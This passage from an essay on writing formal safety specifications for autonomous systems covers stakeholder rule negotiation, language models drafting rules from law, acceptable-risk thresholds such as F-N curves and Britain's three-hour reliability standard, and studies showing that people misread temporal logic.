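A related experiment suggests that a rule set may be free of conflicts only because it covers little. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, asked a philosopher and a psychologist to write rules for a lung-disease app without guidance. They produced 19 rules with no conflicts. A lawyer and a doctor followed a systematic guide for a robot that helps people with dementia, and produced 57 rules with 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. The pairs then swapped systems and used both the guide and the checker. They ended with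 28 and 26 rules and no remaining faults, but needed at least twice as long as the guided pair had without the checker. The participants were again co-authors, and with only two pairs, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the people or the systems.

The tools can also make it look as if stakeholders have settled a conflict when the people with the most at stake were absent. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) studies a network of body sensors that monitors patients' health. The checker found a conflict that arises when a patient withdraws consent to some of the tracking while the system is monitoring her outdoors. Her choice requires the monitoring to stop, but the system's medical purpose requires it to continue.

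The system's engineer and two requirements experts negotiated a solution. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the rule that restricted outdoor tracking. This may be a sensible compromise, but no patient took part in the negotiation, and a patient who withdrew consent might have expected the tracking to stop.

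*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine rules for a robot that helps diabetes patients exercise and keep to their diets. Four academics who had published on SLEEC methods reviewed the rules and disagreed about a clause that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought it protected the patient's autonomy, while another saw it as a legal requirement, and the team adopted the legal reading. The clause stayed the same, but the reason behind it could matter later, for example if the law changed to allow more sharing. In all 750 situations the team simulated, the software chose the action the rules required. That is very good evidence that the robot follows its rules, but the case for the rules themselves rests on four interviews with specialists.

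### Rules that language models draft and repair

An experienced coder can translate only four or five pages of law a day into formal logic, according to anecdotal evidence reported in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have tried to speed this up by using language models for three tasks.

One use of language models is to supply common sense that the rules leave out. Suppose one rule tells a device to mute notifications when its battery is low, and another tells it to send the user a warning when its battery is low. A person would see the problem, but a checker treats "mute notifications" and "send warning" as unrelated labels. Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to propose links between such labels in the nine systems from the main evaluation. The stakeholders accepted 53 of its 103 proposals and rejected the rest. Adding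 the accepted links exposed 13 more faults, six of them conflicts. Reviewing the proposals took between 4 and 30 minutes per system, so the model seems to have been worth using despite its errors.

Language models can also suggest repairs. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents a tool that explains each conflict in plain language and offers two ways to resolve it. Two small groups of experts in fields such as law and ethics had 25 minutes to repair a set of rules containing deliberate faults. With the model's help, both groups fixed all four faults, one of them in half the time. Working on a different system without the model, each group fixed only two. Participants liked the explanations but found syntax errors in some suggestions.

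The study measured how fast the groups worked and whether the checker accepted the result, but not whether the repairs were good. For the fall and the smoke alarm, a model could offer the shorter ban or the exception for smoke, and either would count as a success if it passed the checker. A tired committee might well take whichever appeared first.

The most ambitious use is to have a model draft the rules from a legal text. Horner and colleagues tried this with the complaints section of an Australian consumer code for telecoms companies, and scored each draft on six questions, including whether it was complete and whether it kept permissions distinct from obligations. In their abstract, they call the match with experts' versions promising, but some drafts contained errors. One left out the general rule that a company must not close a complaint, and kept only the exceptions that allow it to.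 Another turned permission to close a complaint with the customer's consent into an obligation to close it. Some joined conditions with "and" where the law had "or". Better instructions removed the confusion between permissions and obligations.

*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) similarly reports that the models' rules resembled those of experts on the surface but deviated systematically in structure and meaning. For example, the models mixed up general rules with subrules and drew conclusions that the law did not support.

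The experiments with GPT-4 and the Australian code used models from 2025 or earlier, and today's would probably make fewer mistakes. But a mistake in a rule is harder to catch than a mistake in a proof, which the proof checker would reject. A rule that uses "must" where the law uses "may" can still be grammatical, be consistent with every other rule, and pass every well-formedness check. Someone who knows what the law is for has to notice the mistake, which they can do only if they can read formal rules.

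### Starting from hazards instead

Makers of medical devices have a more established way to arrive at safety requirements, called hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways a device can hurt someone, trace each one back to its possible causes, and write requirements that block those causes. In the Generic Infusion Pump project, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration worked with the University of Pennsylvania and other academic partners to do this for pumps that deliver drugs into a patient's body, where the hazards include an overdose or air in the line. Some of these pumps let patients give themselves an extra dose of painkiller by pressing a button. One requirement is that these pumps must not allow an extra dose during their start-up self-test.

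This approach suits a pump because nearly everyone agrees that an overdose is bad, so stakeholders have less to negotiate than when a care robot must weigh safety against a refusal. It also lets reviewers partly check for completeness by looking for listed hazards that have no requirement. SLEEC teams could use a hazard analysis in the same way when they check for insufficiency, although the list will contain only what its authors regard as hazards.

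Patients could have added to that list. After each extra dose, the pump's button stops working for a set time to prevent an overdose. A patient who has pressed it in pain and received nothing could point out that untreated pain is also a harm, and that the pump should at least show whether it is withholding a dose or has broken down. Patients and nurses may also know that relatives sometimes press the button for a sleeping patient. This defeats a natural safeguard, because a patient who has had too much of the drug usually becomes too drowsy to press the button.

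They have a strong claim to be heard on how long the button should stay inactive, though they would have less to say about the self-test or air bubbles, where engineers know more. A shorter wait means less pain but a slightly higher chance of an overdose. Hazard analysis can identify both harms, and a "when, then, unless" rule can record the chosen wait, but somebody still has to decide how much extra risk the relief is worth.

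## Setting the numbers for acceptable risk

The waiting time on the pump's button and the one-in-a-thousand cap on power cuts are numbers that people have to choose. Older industries have had decades to choose theirs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Companies that build the most advanced AI models more often set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. Many also rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline.

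Using current performance as a baseline seems to avoid the argument about numbers, but it can leave existing problems in place. European transport regulation has a principle of this kind, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. A grid company could likewise promise that its AI controller will disconnect people no more often than today's engineers do. The controller could be proven to meet that promise while a village with a bad supply saw no improvement.

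Some uses of AI have no record to serve as a baseline. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) gives the examples of emergency response, real-time collision avoidance and acute triage, where people used to act on instinct and nobody agreed on a failure rate. The paper calls for public deliberation to set one and reports that no major jurisdiction has done so. Its model is the expert consensus behind aviation's one-in-a-billion standard, though expert consensus is different from public deliberation.

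### Fifty deaths in one accident

ARIA's 2024 call asked for ways to elicit societal risk curves, which are usually frequency-fatality curves, or F-N curves. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. An accident that kills 80 people counts towards the frequency at 10, 50 and 80 deaths, but not at 100. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same chart and ask that a chemical plant's curve, for example, stay below it.

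To draw a straight limit line (both axes are logarithmic), the regulator needs one fixed point and a slope. Britain's fixed point is in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 framework of the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety. If an accident at a single major industrial site could kill 50 people or more, HSE proposes to regard the risk as intolerable when the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The rest of the line then follows from:

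F(N) = 1/5,000 × (50/N)^α

Here α is the steepness of the line, which has a slope of −α. Engineers call a line with α = 1 risk neutral and one with α = 2 risk averse, according to TU Delft's online textbook chapter *Safety Standards*.

| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly frequency, slope −1 | Highest yearly frequency, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
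| 500 or more | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in a million |

The steeper line is ten times stricter than the other about accidents that kill 500. Because both lines pass through the same point at 50 deaths, it is also ten times more lenient about accidents that kill five, which the label "risk averse" hides.

The Dutch criterion for industrial sites uses the steeper slope but sets the line at 1 in 1,000 per year for one death. At 50 deaths it allows only 1 in 2.5 million per year, which is 500 times stricter than the British figure. Dutch authorities treat the line as a reference. They may approve a site that exceeds it if they give reasons, and they must justify the risk even for a site below it.

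A verifier needs the limits as formulas. With the British fixed point, they might read:

```
P≤0.0002    [ F≤8760 accident_kills_50_or_more ]

P≤0.00002   [ F≤8760 accident_kills_500_or_more ]   (slope −1)
P≤0.000002  [ F≤8760 accident_kills_500_or_more ]   (slope −2)
```

(The F inside the brackets is temporal logic's "at some point within", not the F of the curve. For events this rare, the yearly frequency and the chance of at least one in a year are nearly equal.) The drafters would keep the first formula and choose one of the other two, which differ by a single zero. That zero would be their whole disagreement about large disasters. They would also need to decide how many points on the line to include. With only these two, an accident that kills 499 people has to meet only the limit for 50.

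Limits this low require a very reliable world model. Even if the model's error rate were one in a million per hour, its chance of failing within a year could be more than 40 times the limit for 50 deaths.

### Choosing the slope

The usual argument for a steep slope is that the public minds one disaster with 1,000 deaths more than 1,000 separate deaths on the roads. A disaster can also do damage that a death count doesn't capture, such as overwhelming every hospital in a region. The argument against a steep slope is that each death matters equally, whatever the size of the accident. If a regulator makes companies spend heavily on preventing rare disasters, they may have less to spend on preventing small accidents, which together could kill more people.

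Researchers can ask people about this directly with what economists call matching questions. *Assessment of the Value for Preventing a Fatality (VPF) (T616 Report)* describes a June 2006 survey about railway deaths, with a sample of 1,033 people designed to be nationally representative. Respondents said how many deaths of one type a safety improvement would need to prevent to be as socially desirable as one that prevented a given number of another type.

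Analysts can turn answers of this kind into a slope. Under a limit line with steepness α, an accident with N deaths in effect counts as N^α times as bad as an accident with one death. If someone considers ten deaths in one crash as bad as ten deaths in ten separate accidents, α is 1. If she considers the crash as bad as 100 deaths in separate accidents, α is 2.

British respondents in rail-safety surveys did not put a significantly higher value on preventing a death in a multiple-fatality accident than in a single-fatality one. This favours the gentler slope, at least for trains. HSE took a similar view in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its advice to inspectors of major hazard sites. There it drew a line with a slope of −1 through the 50-death point. It also told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths, because researchers had questioned building an aversion to large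 accidents into the mathematics. HSE has since withdrawn this advice, but the 2001 framework remains. In June 2025 HSE was moving the framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

The 50-death point goes back to Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. The figure therefore has some democratic authority, although nobody seems to have systematically asked the public for a number. It also reflects a situation in which the installations already existed and closing them would have been expensive. HSE applies stricter criteria when a developer wants to build new homes beside a chemical plant, because refusing permission is relatively cheap.

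HSE warns that the point applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A grid company that used it would have to explain why a blackout is comparable to a refinery explosion. The explanation might not be very convincing, since a blackout's deaths would probably be scattered across thousands of homes, and doctors might never link some of them to the power cut.

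### The risk to one person

An F-N curve counts deaths without regard to who dies, so a controller that spreads power cuts around can have the same curve as one that always cuts off the same street. Regulators therefore set a second limit, on the risk to any individual. Where a hazard benefits society but endangers members of the public who did not choose it, HSE limits each person's risk of death to 1 in 10,000 per year.

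Suppose that whenever the grid controller cuts power, it cuts off the street where the person on the ventilator lives, and that each cut has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of killing her. The specification allows a 1-in-1,000 chance of a cut each year, so her yearly risk of death could be as high as 1 in 10,000. That is HSE's limit, even though the original formula looked very cautious.

Dutch flood experts have proposed a way to work backwards from an individual limit to the limit on failures:

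highest failure probability = β × 10⁻⁴ ÷ probability of death if a failure happens

The starting point of 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000, is roughly a young man's yearly risk of dying in traffic. The factor β adjusts it for how voluntary the risk is and how much the person gains from it. β is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving, 0.1 for living behind a dyke and 0.01 for living near a factory. If relying on the grid is like living behind a dyke, the chance of a power cut on the ventilator user's street must be at most 1 in 10,000, ten times stricter than the original cap. If relying on the grid is more like living near a factory, the limit is 1 in 100,000.

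The experts took these factors from accident statistics, assuming that the risks people run show what society accepts. That assumption is shaky, since some people live behind a weak dyke because they cannot afford to move, and others do not know it is weak. The method also gives no firm answer for the grid, because people do not choose to have their power cut but benefit greatly from having electricity the rest of the time.

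HSE calculates risk for "hypothetical persons", such as someone who lives at a fixed point near a plant, rather than for every real person. It creates separate hypothetical persons for groups that face different dangers. Assessors of nuclear plants use three for people outside the site, with habits that would expose them to the highest realistic doses of radiation. Drafters of a grid specification could also use hypothetical persons, including one whose ventilator has a four-hour battery. Real patients could then compare their circumstances with hers and object if her battery lasted longer than theirs.

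Under the British approach, a risk just below the limit is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable, a duty that is hard to capture in a formula. The operator must pay for further safety measures unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The withdrawn HSE guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65m in 2008 money, and mentioned a suggestion that companies should spend up to ten times the benefit when a risk is close to the limit. A verifier that checks only the limit would pass a controller at 0.99 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, and the owner of the first would have no reason to improve it. To keep the British duty, the drafters would need to add a rule about cost or have a human regulator who keeps asking what else the company could do.

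### Three hours without enough power

Most power cuts kill nobody, so limits on deaths leave out much of what people mind about them. Britain's reliability standard is based on money instead. The standard, set in regulations in 2014, is a "loss of load expectation" of three hours a year, which is the long-run average number of hours in which supply is expected to fall short of demand. When the British government proposed it, France also had a three-hour target, while the Netherlands had four hours and Ireland eight.

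The UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) derives the British figure by comparing the cost of a new power station with the cost of going without electricity:

1. One extra kilowatt of generating capacity, from the cheapest suitable new gas plant, costs £47.18 a year.
2. In each hour of shortage, that kilowatt supplies one kilowatt-hour that customers would otherwise lose.
3. Customers value lost electricity at £16,950 per megawatt-hour, or £16.95 per kilowatt-hour. This is the *value of lost load*.
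4. The extra kilowatt is therefore worth buying as long as shortages last more than 47.18 ÷ 16.95 = 2.78 hours a year.

Below 2.78 hours, customers would pay more for the plant than the avoided shortages are worth to them. If the value of lost load doubles, the answer halves:

| Value of lost load used | £ per megawatt-hour | Hours of shortage a year |
|---|---|---|
| Households only | 10,290 | 4.59 |
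| Weighted average | 16,950 | 2.78 |
| Twice the average | 33,900 | 1.39 |
| Small and medium-sized businesses only | 35,490 | 1.33 |

The standard changes by a factor of more than three depending on whether it is based on households or businesses. Officials weighted the two groups by how much electricity they use, which gives businesses about 26% of the weight. They left out large industrial customers, reasoning that they could adjust their demand when prices rose or be paid to use less. The price of turbines also affects the standard. At the average value of lost load, the low and high estimates of a new plant's cost give standards of 1.88 and 3.91 hours, so the acceptable amount of shortage can change even if people's feelings about power cuts stay the same.

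The values came from a survey by the consultancy London Economics, in which households and small businesses chose between hypothetical power cuts of different lengths, at different times of the day and year. The consultancy estimated how much people would pay to avoid a cut and how much they would want as compensation for one. Officials used the compensation figure, which was higher, as it usually is in such surveys. They reasoned that people feel they already own a reliable supply, so asking what they would pay to keep it would undervalue it. The argument is sensible, but it is also a judgement about who is entitled to what, and using the higher figure made the standard stricter.

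Whichever question the researchers ask, the average mostly hides the answer of the person on the ventilator. She might want an enormous sum to accept a four-hour cut, or say that no sum would be enough. A neighbour short of money might accept very little. Electricity North West, which runs a regional network, notes in its *VoLL summary factsheet* that the value varies significantly between groups of customers, while British practice applies a single figure to everyone.

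### What the three hours leave out

In formal terms, the standard limits an average instead of a probability. Some probabilistic logics can express this, roughly as:

E≤3 [ hours of shortage within 8760 ]

A grid with three hours of shortages every year meets this limit, and so does one with no shortages for nine years and 30 hours in the tenth, because the limit applies to the average. It also counts an hour of slight shortage the same as an hour of severe shortage. LCP Delta and Frontier Economics' *Exploring reliability standard metrics in net zero transition*, a study for the government, warns that the three-hour measure may not be enough for a fully decarbonised grid, which faces new kinds of risk. One example is a long spell of dark, windless winter weather.

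In Britain, an hour counts as a "shortage" once the system operator has to take emergency measures, such as reducing the voltage, even though these may prevent any disconnections. But the survey asked people about actual power cuts. The *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), which independent experts wrote for the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), points out this mismatch. The calculation applies the full cost of a power cut to hours in which people might not lose power, so it probably produces a stricter standard than the survey supports.

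The same division can be run in reverse to test a proposed limit. Suppose the imaginary grid controller keeps to its cap of one disconnection in 1,000 years, each disconnection lasts three hours, and the only way to prevent one is to build more plant. Customers would then be disconnected for an average of 0.003 hours a year. To justify that on cost alone, they would have to value electricity at 47.18 ÷ 0.003, or about £15,700 per kilowatt-hour, more than 900 times what they said in the survey. The cap might still be right for a hospital or a street where someone relies on a ventilator. Applying it to every home in the country would need a very strong justification, and whoever proposed it may not have realised how much it would cost customers.

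British officials have not stuck to three hours either. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid, recommends each year how much capacity the government should buy. For each possible amount, it works out the cost of buying too much or too little under a range of scenarios, then picks the amount whose highest cost is lowest. This has led to fewer than three expected hours of shortage in recent years. In 2025 and 2026 NESO also added a safety margin to keep reliability at the level ministers had previously accepted. For the winter of 2027/28, the margin makes up 0.4 of the 5.0 gigawatts it recommended buying in the auction held a year ahead.

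DESNZ's panel describes this pattern as the "revealed preferences" of NESO and the ministers concerned. It also notes that a blackout would do some harm to NESO's reputation, while buying too much costs NESO nothing. The panel has seen no evidence that NESO has substantially exploited this. Customers pay for the excess, and they may well want the extra reliability, but the survey behind the standard does not show that they do.

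The gap between the official number and actual practice is dangerous in formal verification because, if engineers copied the three-hour standard into a specification, a controller could be proven to meet it while making the grid less reliable than it is now. The panel recommended in 2025 that the government consider updating the standard, but the government had not done so by the time of the panel's 2026 report. The calculation behind the standard uses figures for the value of lost load and the cost of a new plant that are both more than ten years old.

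### Weights for scarce organs

A cap on harm is little help in specifying who should come first. However well a hospital allocates donated organs, some patients will go without, so its allocation rule must weight the different reasons for choosing one patient over another.

The transplant network in the United States ranks people who need a lung by a score that adds up points for several goals. These include medical urgency, expected survival after the transplant and how hard it is to find the patient a match. To help set the weights, the network asked patients, professionals and members of the public to compare the goals in pairs. A simplified score with two goals would be:

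score = w₁ × urgency + w₂ × expected survival

Suppose two patients, Ana and Ben, are waiting for a lung. Ana scores 0.9 for urgency and 0.4 for survival, and Ben scores 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, Ana gets 0.65 and Ben 0.60, so she receives the lung. If urgency has a weight of 0.4 and survival 0.6, Ana gets 0.60 and Ben 0.62, so he receives it. A verifier could prove that the software always offers a lung to the highest-scoring suitable patient, but this would be true under either set of weights.

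Well-chosen weights can still produce unfair results if the points they multiply are badly scaled. Patients with blood type O can generally receive only type O lungs, while patients with other blood types can use those lungs too. After the lung score came into use, the network had to increase the points for type O because those patients were at a disadvantage. Survey respondents who compared "urgency" with "ease of matching" could not have been expected to foresee this. People's approval of a proposed score means little unless they have seen which patients would receive organs under it, as well as the list of weights.

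### How steady the answers are

All these methods assume that people have fairly settled views. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) gave the same people the same choices between kidney patients on repeated occasions, and some of the answers changed. The list of open problems in ARIA's call cites this study on the limitations of existing approaches.

One reply is to ask more than once. Suppose a person has a settled preference for Ana but picks Ben by mistake 15% of the time. If researchers ask three times and take her most common answer, the chance of error falls to about 6%, provided her slips are independent. This corrects lapses of attention, but it does not help if she is truly torn between the two patients, because she then has no settled preference and combining her answers only makes it look as though she does. Researchers could at least record how often she switched, so that whoever sets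 the weights knows which ones rest on firm opinions.

Repetition also cannot remove a bias that comes from the question itself. People who want more compensation for a power cut than they would pay to avoid one may give both answers consistently. Discussion could help more, since participants can compare their two answers and explain the difference, though they may conclude that both are right. How researchers conduct the interview may matter less. For example, face-to-face and internet surveys about rail deaths gave closely matching results.

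Britain's two surveys on power cuts, taken more than a decade apart, give almost the same value for lost electricity. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* puts it at £23,271 per megawatt-hour, against £23,575 in the older survey, both in 2025 prices. Customers now want less compensation for a short cut, but they also use less electricity, so the smaller sum is divided by fewer megawatt-hours.

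NERA suggests that compensation fell because more devices have batteries, internet connections have improved, and people may worry less about cuts as they become rarer. Pressure on household budgets is another possible reason, and a more troubling one. If people accept less compensation because they need the money, a calculation based on their answers would give poorer people a less reliable supply.

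The unit can also mislead. NERA found that customers care more about avoiding a power cut in winter than in summer, yet the value per megawatt-hour is lower in winter. Suppose a household wants £12 in compensation for an hour's cut in winter, when it uses one kilowatt-hour, and £10 in summer, when it uses half a kilowatt-hour. The value per kilowatt-hour is then £12 in winter and £20 in summer. An engineer who wrongly took these values to mean that households mind winter cuts less might write a specification that protects them too little in winter.

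## Testing whether people understand the formal text

Suppose a patients' group signs a rule for the grid controller that says "a disconnected street stays disconnected until the reserve supply is ready". Engineers want the rule to prevent the controller from reconnecting streets too early. The group assumes that power will return once the reserve is ready. But "until" in temporal logic requires nothing after that moment, so the controller could leave the street without power all night and still be proved to follow the rule. The group's signature therefore doesn't show that it agreed to the rule's formal meaning.

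An automated check for conflicts would miss this gap, so a person has to notice it. Experiments suggest that people are bad at this.

### Capture the flag

Researchers often claim that people can easily interpret formal specifications. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic. Three cited social science research in support, and none of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

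Siu and his co-authors then tested it on 62 people. Most were volunteers from the general public, and 13 counted as familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases out of a pool of 60. A case showed the starting position in a simple game of capture the flag, along with a specification for the blue team's movements. There were three possible answers:

- Every plan that meets the specification wins the game.
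- No plan can meet the specification.
- Some plan meets the specification and still loses.

The specifications used signal temporal logic (STL), a version of temporal logic for quantities that vary over time, such as position. Participants saw them as raw formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. None was longer than a paragraph, and Siu told MIT News that anything in a real system would be much longer.

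On average, participants got 45% right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing at random among three answers. They would have done better by answering "valid" every time, which would have averaged about 50% because half of the 60 specifications were valid.

People preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly.

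Participants erred towards approval. They were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that let the blue team lose. They may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Someone who reviews a grid rule by picturing only an ordinary winter evening could make the same mistake. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence didn't help to identify errors. Among those familiar with formal methods, the difference in confidence was not significant.

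The game was artificial and the task was new to all the participants, so Siu and colleagues don't claim that the same error rates would apply to real robots. The task was also hard because they had to consider every plan that a specification allowed. But anyone who approves a safety specification has to do the same, usually with a longer text.

### What people misread

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied which mistakes people make with temporal logic. They began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed an error in his introduction to the logic. They surveyed three groups of students on a logic course (90, 57 and 11 people) and 29 researchers who had used or studied temporal logic.

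In the later rounds, students made mistakes in about a quarter of their translations from logic into English and in almost half of those from English into logic. The researchers did better, but still got 15% and 28% wrong, respectively. Several mistakes recurred so often that they look like misconceptions rather than slips. The table applies four of them to invented grid rules.

| Rule | Common misreading | What the logic means |
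|---|---|---|
| The street is off until the reserve is ready | The street comes back on when the reserve is ready | The street may stay off afterwards |
| The crew is on standby until power returns | Power might never return | Power must return at some point |
| If a ventilator is in use, the power is on | This applies at all times | This applies only at the first moment, unless "always" comes before it |
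| There is a warning and a cut | The warning comes first | Both happen at the same moment |

Leaving out "always" was the most common error when people wrote formulas, and the researchers made it too. With that error, a grid rule meant to protect someone on a ventilator at all times would protect them only for the first hour of the year.

Replacing symbols with English words can cause new mistakes. One tool used "after" to mean "in the next state", but some students wrote it between two events, as in ordinary English. The tool accepted the formula but gave it a different meaning from the one they intended. Greenman and his co-authors renamed the operator for their last round. "Unless" causes similar trouble in the care robot's rules.

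### Attempts to help readers

An obvious remedy is to make reviewers work through examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 people and a similar game. Participants in two groups had to draw three routes that obeyed the specification and won before calling it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost before calling it invalid. In one of these groups, software rejected any route that broke the specification. A control group answered without having to draw routes.

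The control group got 62% right, compared with 66% for those who drew routes without feedback and 67% for those who drew them with feedback. These differences were not significant, even though drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. Scores were higher than in the first study partly because there were only two possible answers. Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were meant to illustrate.

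When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They understood the specification well enough to find winning routes, but missed that it also allowed a losing one.

Programmers have the same trouble with ordinary code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's output. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. More experienced programmers did no better. For one function, 92% recognised the correct assertion but only 10% spotted the incorrect one.

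Plain-language explanations did not improve these judgements. Explanations that left out part of an assertion led to less accurate judgements than exact explanations did, and made people more confident than they were with no explanation. This is worrying for public consultation, where a short summary of a long rule is bound to leave things out.

*Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming for Formal Methods* (2024) reports that people understood examples better when a tool drew them in a familiar layout, such as stations in their places on a map, instead of as a generic network of boxes and arrows. With the familiar layout, people answered 63% of questions about an example correctly, compared with 48% for the generic one. In a separate test, participants spotted a faulty example and explained what was wrong with it 71% of the time, compared with 43%. The participants had some background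 in computing, and they judged single examples rather than everything a rule allows. The results are still useful because reviewers can be asked about single examples too.

Some evidence also supports letting people test their own expectations. *Probeable Problems for Beginner-level Programming-with-AI Contests* (2024) cites work on Examplar, a tool that improved students' understanding of programming tasks. A student writes the output she expects for a given input, and the tool shows whether it is correct.

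### Eleven reviewers and one bad rule

Adding more weak reviewers and taking a majority vote can make a fault less likely to be caught. Suppose, for illustration, that 11 people review a bad specification independently and each has a 30% chance of spotting the fault. A majority, meaning at least six of them, will spot it only about 8% of the time, well below the 30% for a single reviewer. The probability that at least one will spot it is 1 − 0.7^11, or about 98%.

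Majority voting improves accuracy when each person is right more often than not. If each of 11 reviewers had a 70% chance of spotting a fault, the majority would catch it 92% of the time. But the experiments on invalid specifications suggest that reviewers can easily be right less than half the time. At the 49% that Kaufman and her co-authors measured for incorrect assertions, the majority would catch the fault only about 47% of the time.

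Letting a single objection stop a specification can also block good ones, because people sometimes object to good rules. The next table assumes that each reviewer wrongly objects to a good specification 10% of the time.

| Objections needed to stop the specification | Bad specifications stopped | Good specifications stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 69% |
| 2 | 89% | 30% |
| 3 | 69% | 9% |
| 6 (a majority) | 8% | 0.03% |

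The assumed rate of 10% may be too low. The programmers misjudged 26% of correct assertions, and at that rate 96% of good specifications would draw an objection from at least one of 11 reviewers.

A single objection should therefore trigger a check instead of a rejection. The organisers could ask the objector for a specific history that worries her, such as an evening on which her street loses power twice. A computer can then determine whether the formula allows it. If it doesn't, she has misread the rule, and the false alarm has taken a few minutes to resolve. If it does and everyone agrees it shouldn't, the drafters have found a fault that ten other people missed. If it does and people disagree about whether it should, their dispute is about values, and no method of counting reading errors can settle it.

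Some people will sense that a rule is wrong without being able to construct a history that shows it. They need help from someone who can, or the procedure will mostly collect input from engineers.

The figure of 98% also depends on the reviewers making independent mistakes. If all 11 rely on the same misleading summary, they may all miss the same fault, and in the extreme case their chance of catching it is 30%, the same as one person's. Adding AI reviewers may not fix this. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) notes that language models, even different ones, tend to make correlated errors when they translate requirements into formal specifications, so a vote among them can preserve the error. Reviewers would probably be more independent if they had different roles and worked separately, using different examples.

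### What to show instead of a formula

People who struggle with a formula can often judge a concrete evening. Suppose the drafters have two candidate rules for homes with a ventilator. One limits each power cut to four hours, while the other limits cuts to four hours a day in total. The rules agree about most evenings, but disagree about this one:

```
17:00 to 20:00   power off
20:00 to 20:10   power on
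20:10 to 23:00   power off
```

The limit on each power cut allows this evening's cuts, but the daily limit forbids them. Someone whose battery lasts four hours can tell, without reading either rule, that the evening would be dangerous. Borderline cases like this are more informative than typical ones because any answer rules out at least one candidate rule.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) automates the search for such cases. Its program lists the formulas up to a certain size that fit a person's answers so far. It finds a history that one formula accepts and another rejects, asks the person whether it is acceptable, and deletes every formula that conflicts with the answer. In tests on 36 target formulas, the program started with ten labelled histories and needed fewer than seven more on average, even with up to 5.1 million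 candidate formulas.

Those tests used a program that never made a mistake in place of a person. With a real person, one wrong answer would delete the formula she wanted. If she has a 95% chance of answering each of 16 questions correctly, and her errors are independent, she has only a 44% chance of getting them all right. Organisers would need to repeat the decisive questions, especially since people sometimes change their answers about who should get a kidney. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also asks the user to choose between two candidate formalisations by judging one concrete case, and it also simulated the user.

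The method works only if the right rule is among the candidates, so the source of the candidates matters. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) took its test material from thousands of incorrect formulas that students submitted for 28 requirements. Drafters could similarly build rival grid rules from the misreadings that Greenman and his co-authors found.

When people compare two evenings, they should be allowed to say that neither is better. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, accept this answer and distinguish it from indifference. Forcing people to pick one would hide the hard choices they need to discuss. Highlighting the differences may make comparisons easier. In *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024), people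 who labelled near-identical texts tended to skip the greyed-out, unchanged parts, and some said the highlighting helped them decide.

Simulated histories are useful for showing what a rule permits over time, but random ones would rarely include the events that the rule limits. If a rule caps the yearly chance of a power cut at one in a thousand, someone who watched 100 random years would have less than a 10% chance of seeing one. The program has to select rare and borderline years and label them as selected, or viewers will think that disasters are common. An existing tool, STL Debugger, generates and plots behaviours that satisfy a formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that the tool helped the paper's own authors, who have backgrounds in logic, to formalise dangerous driving situations. This is encouraging, but the evidence is experts' accounts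 of their own experience rather than results from a trial.

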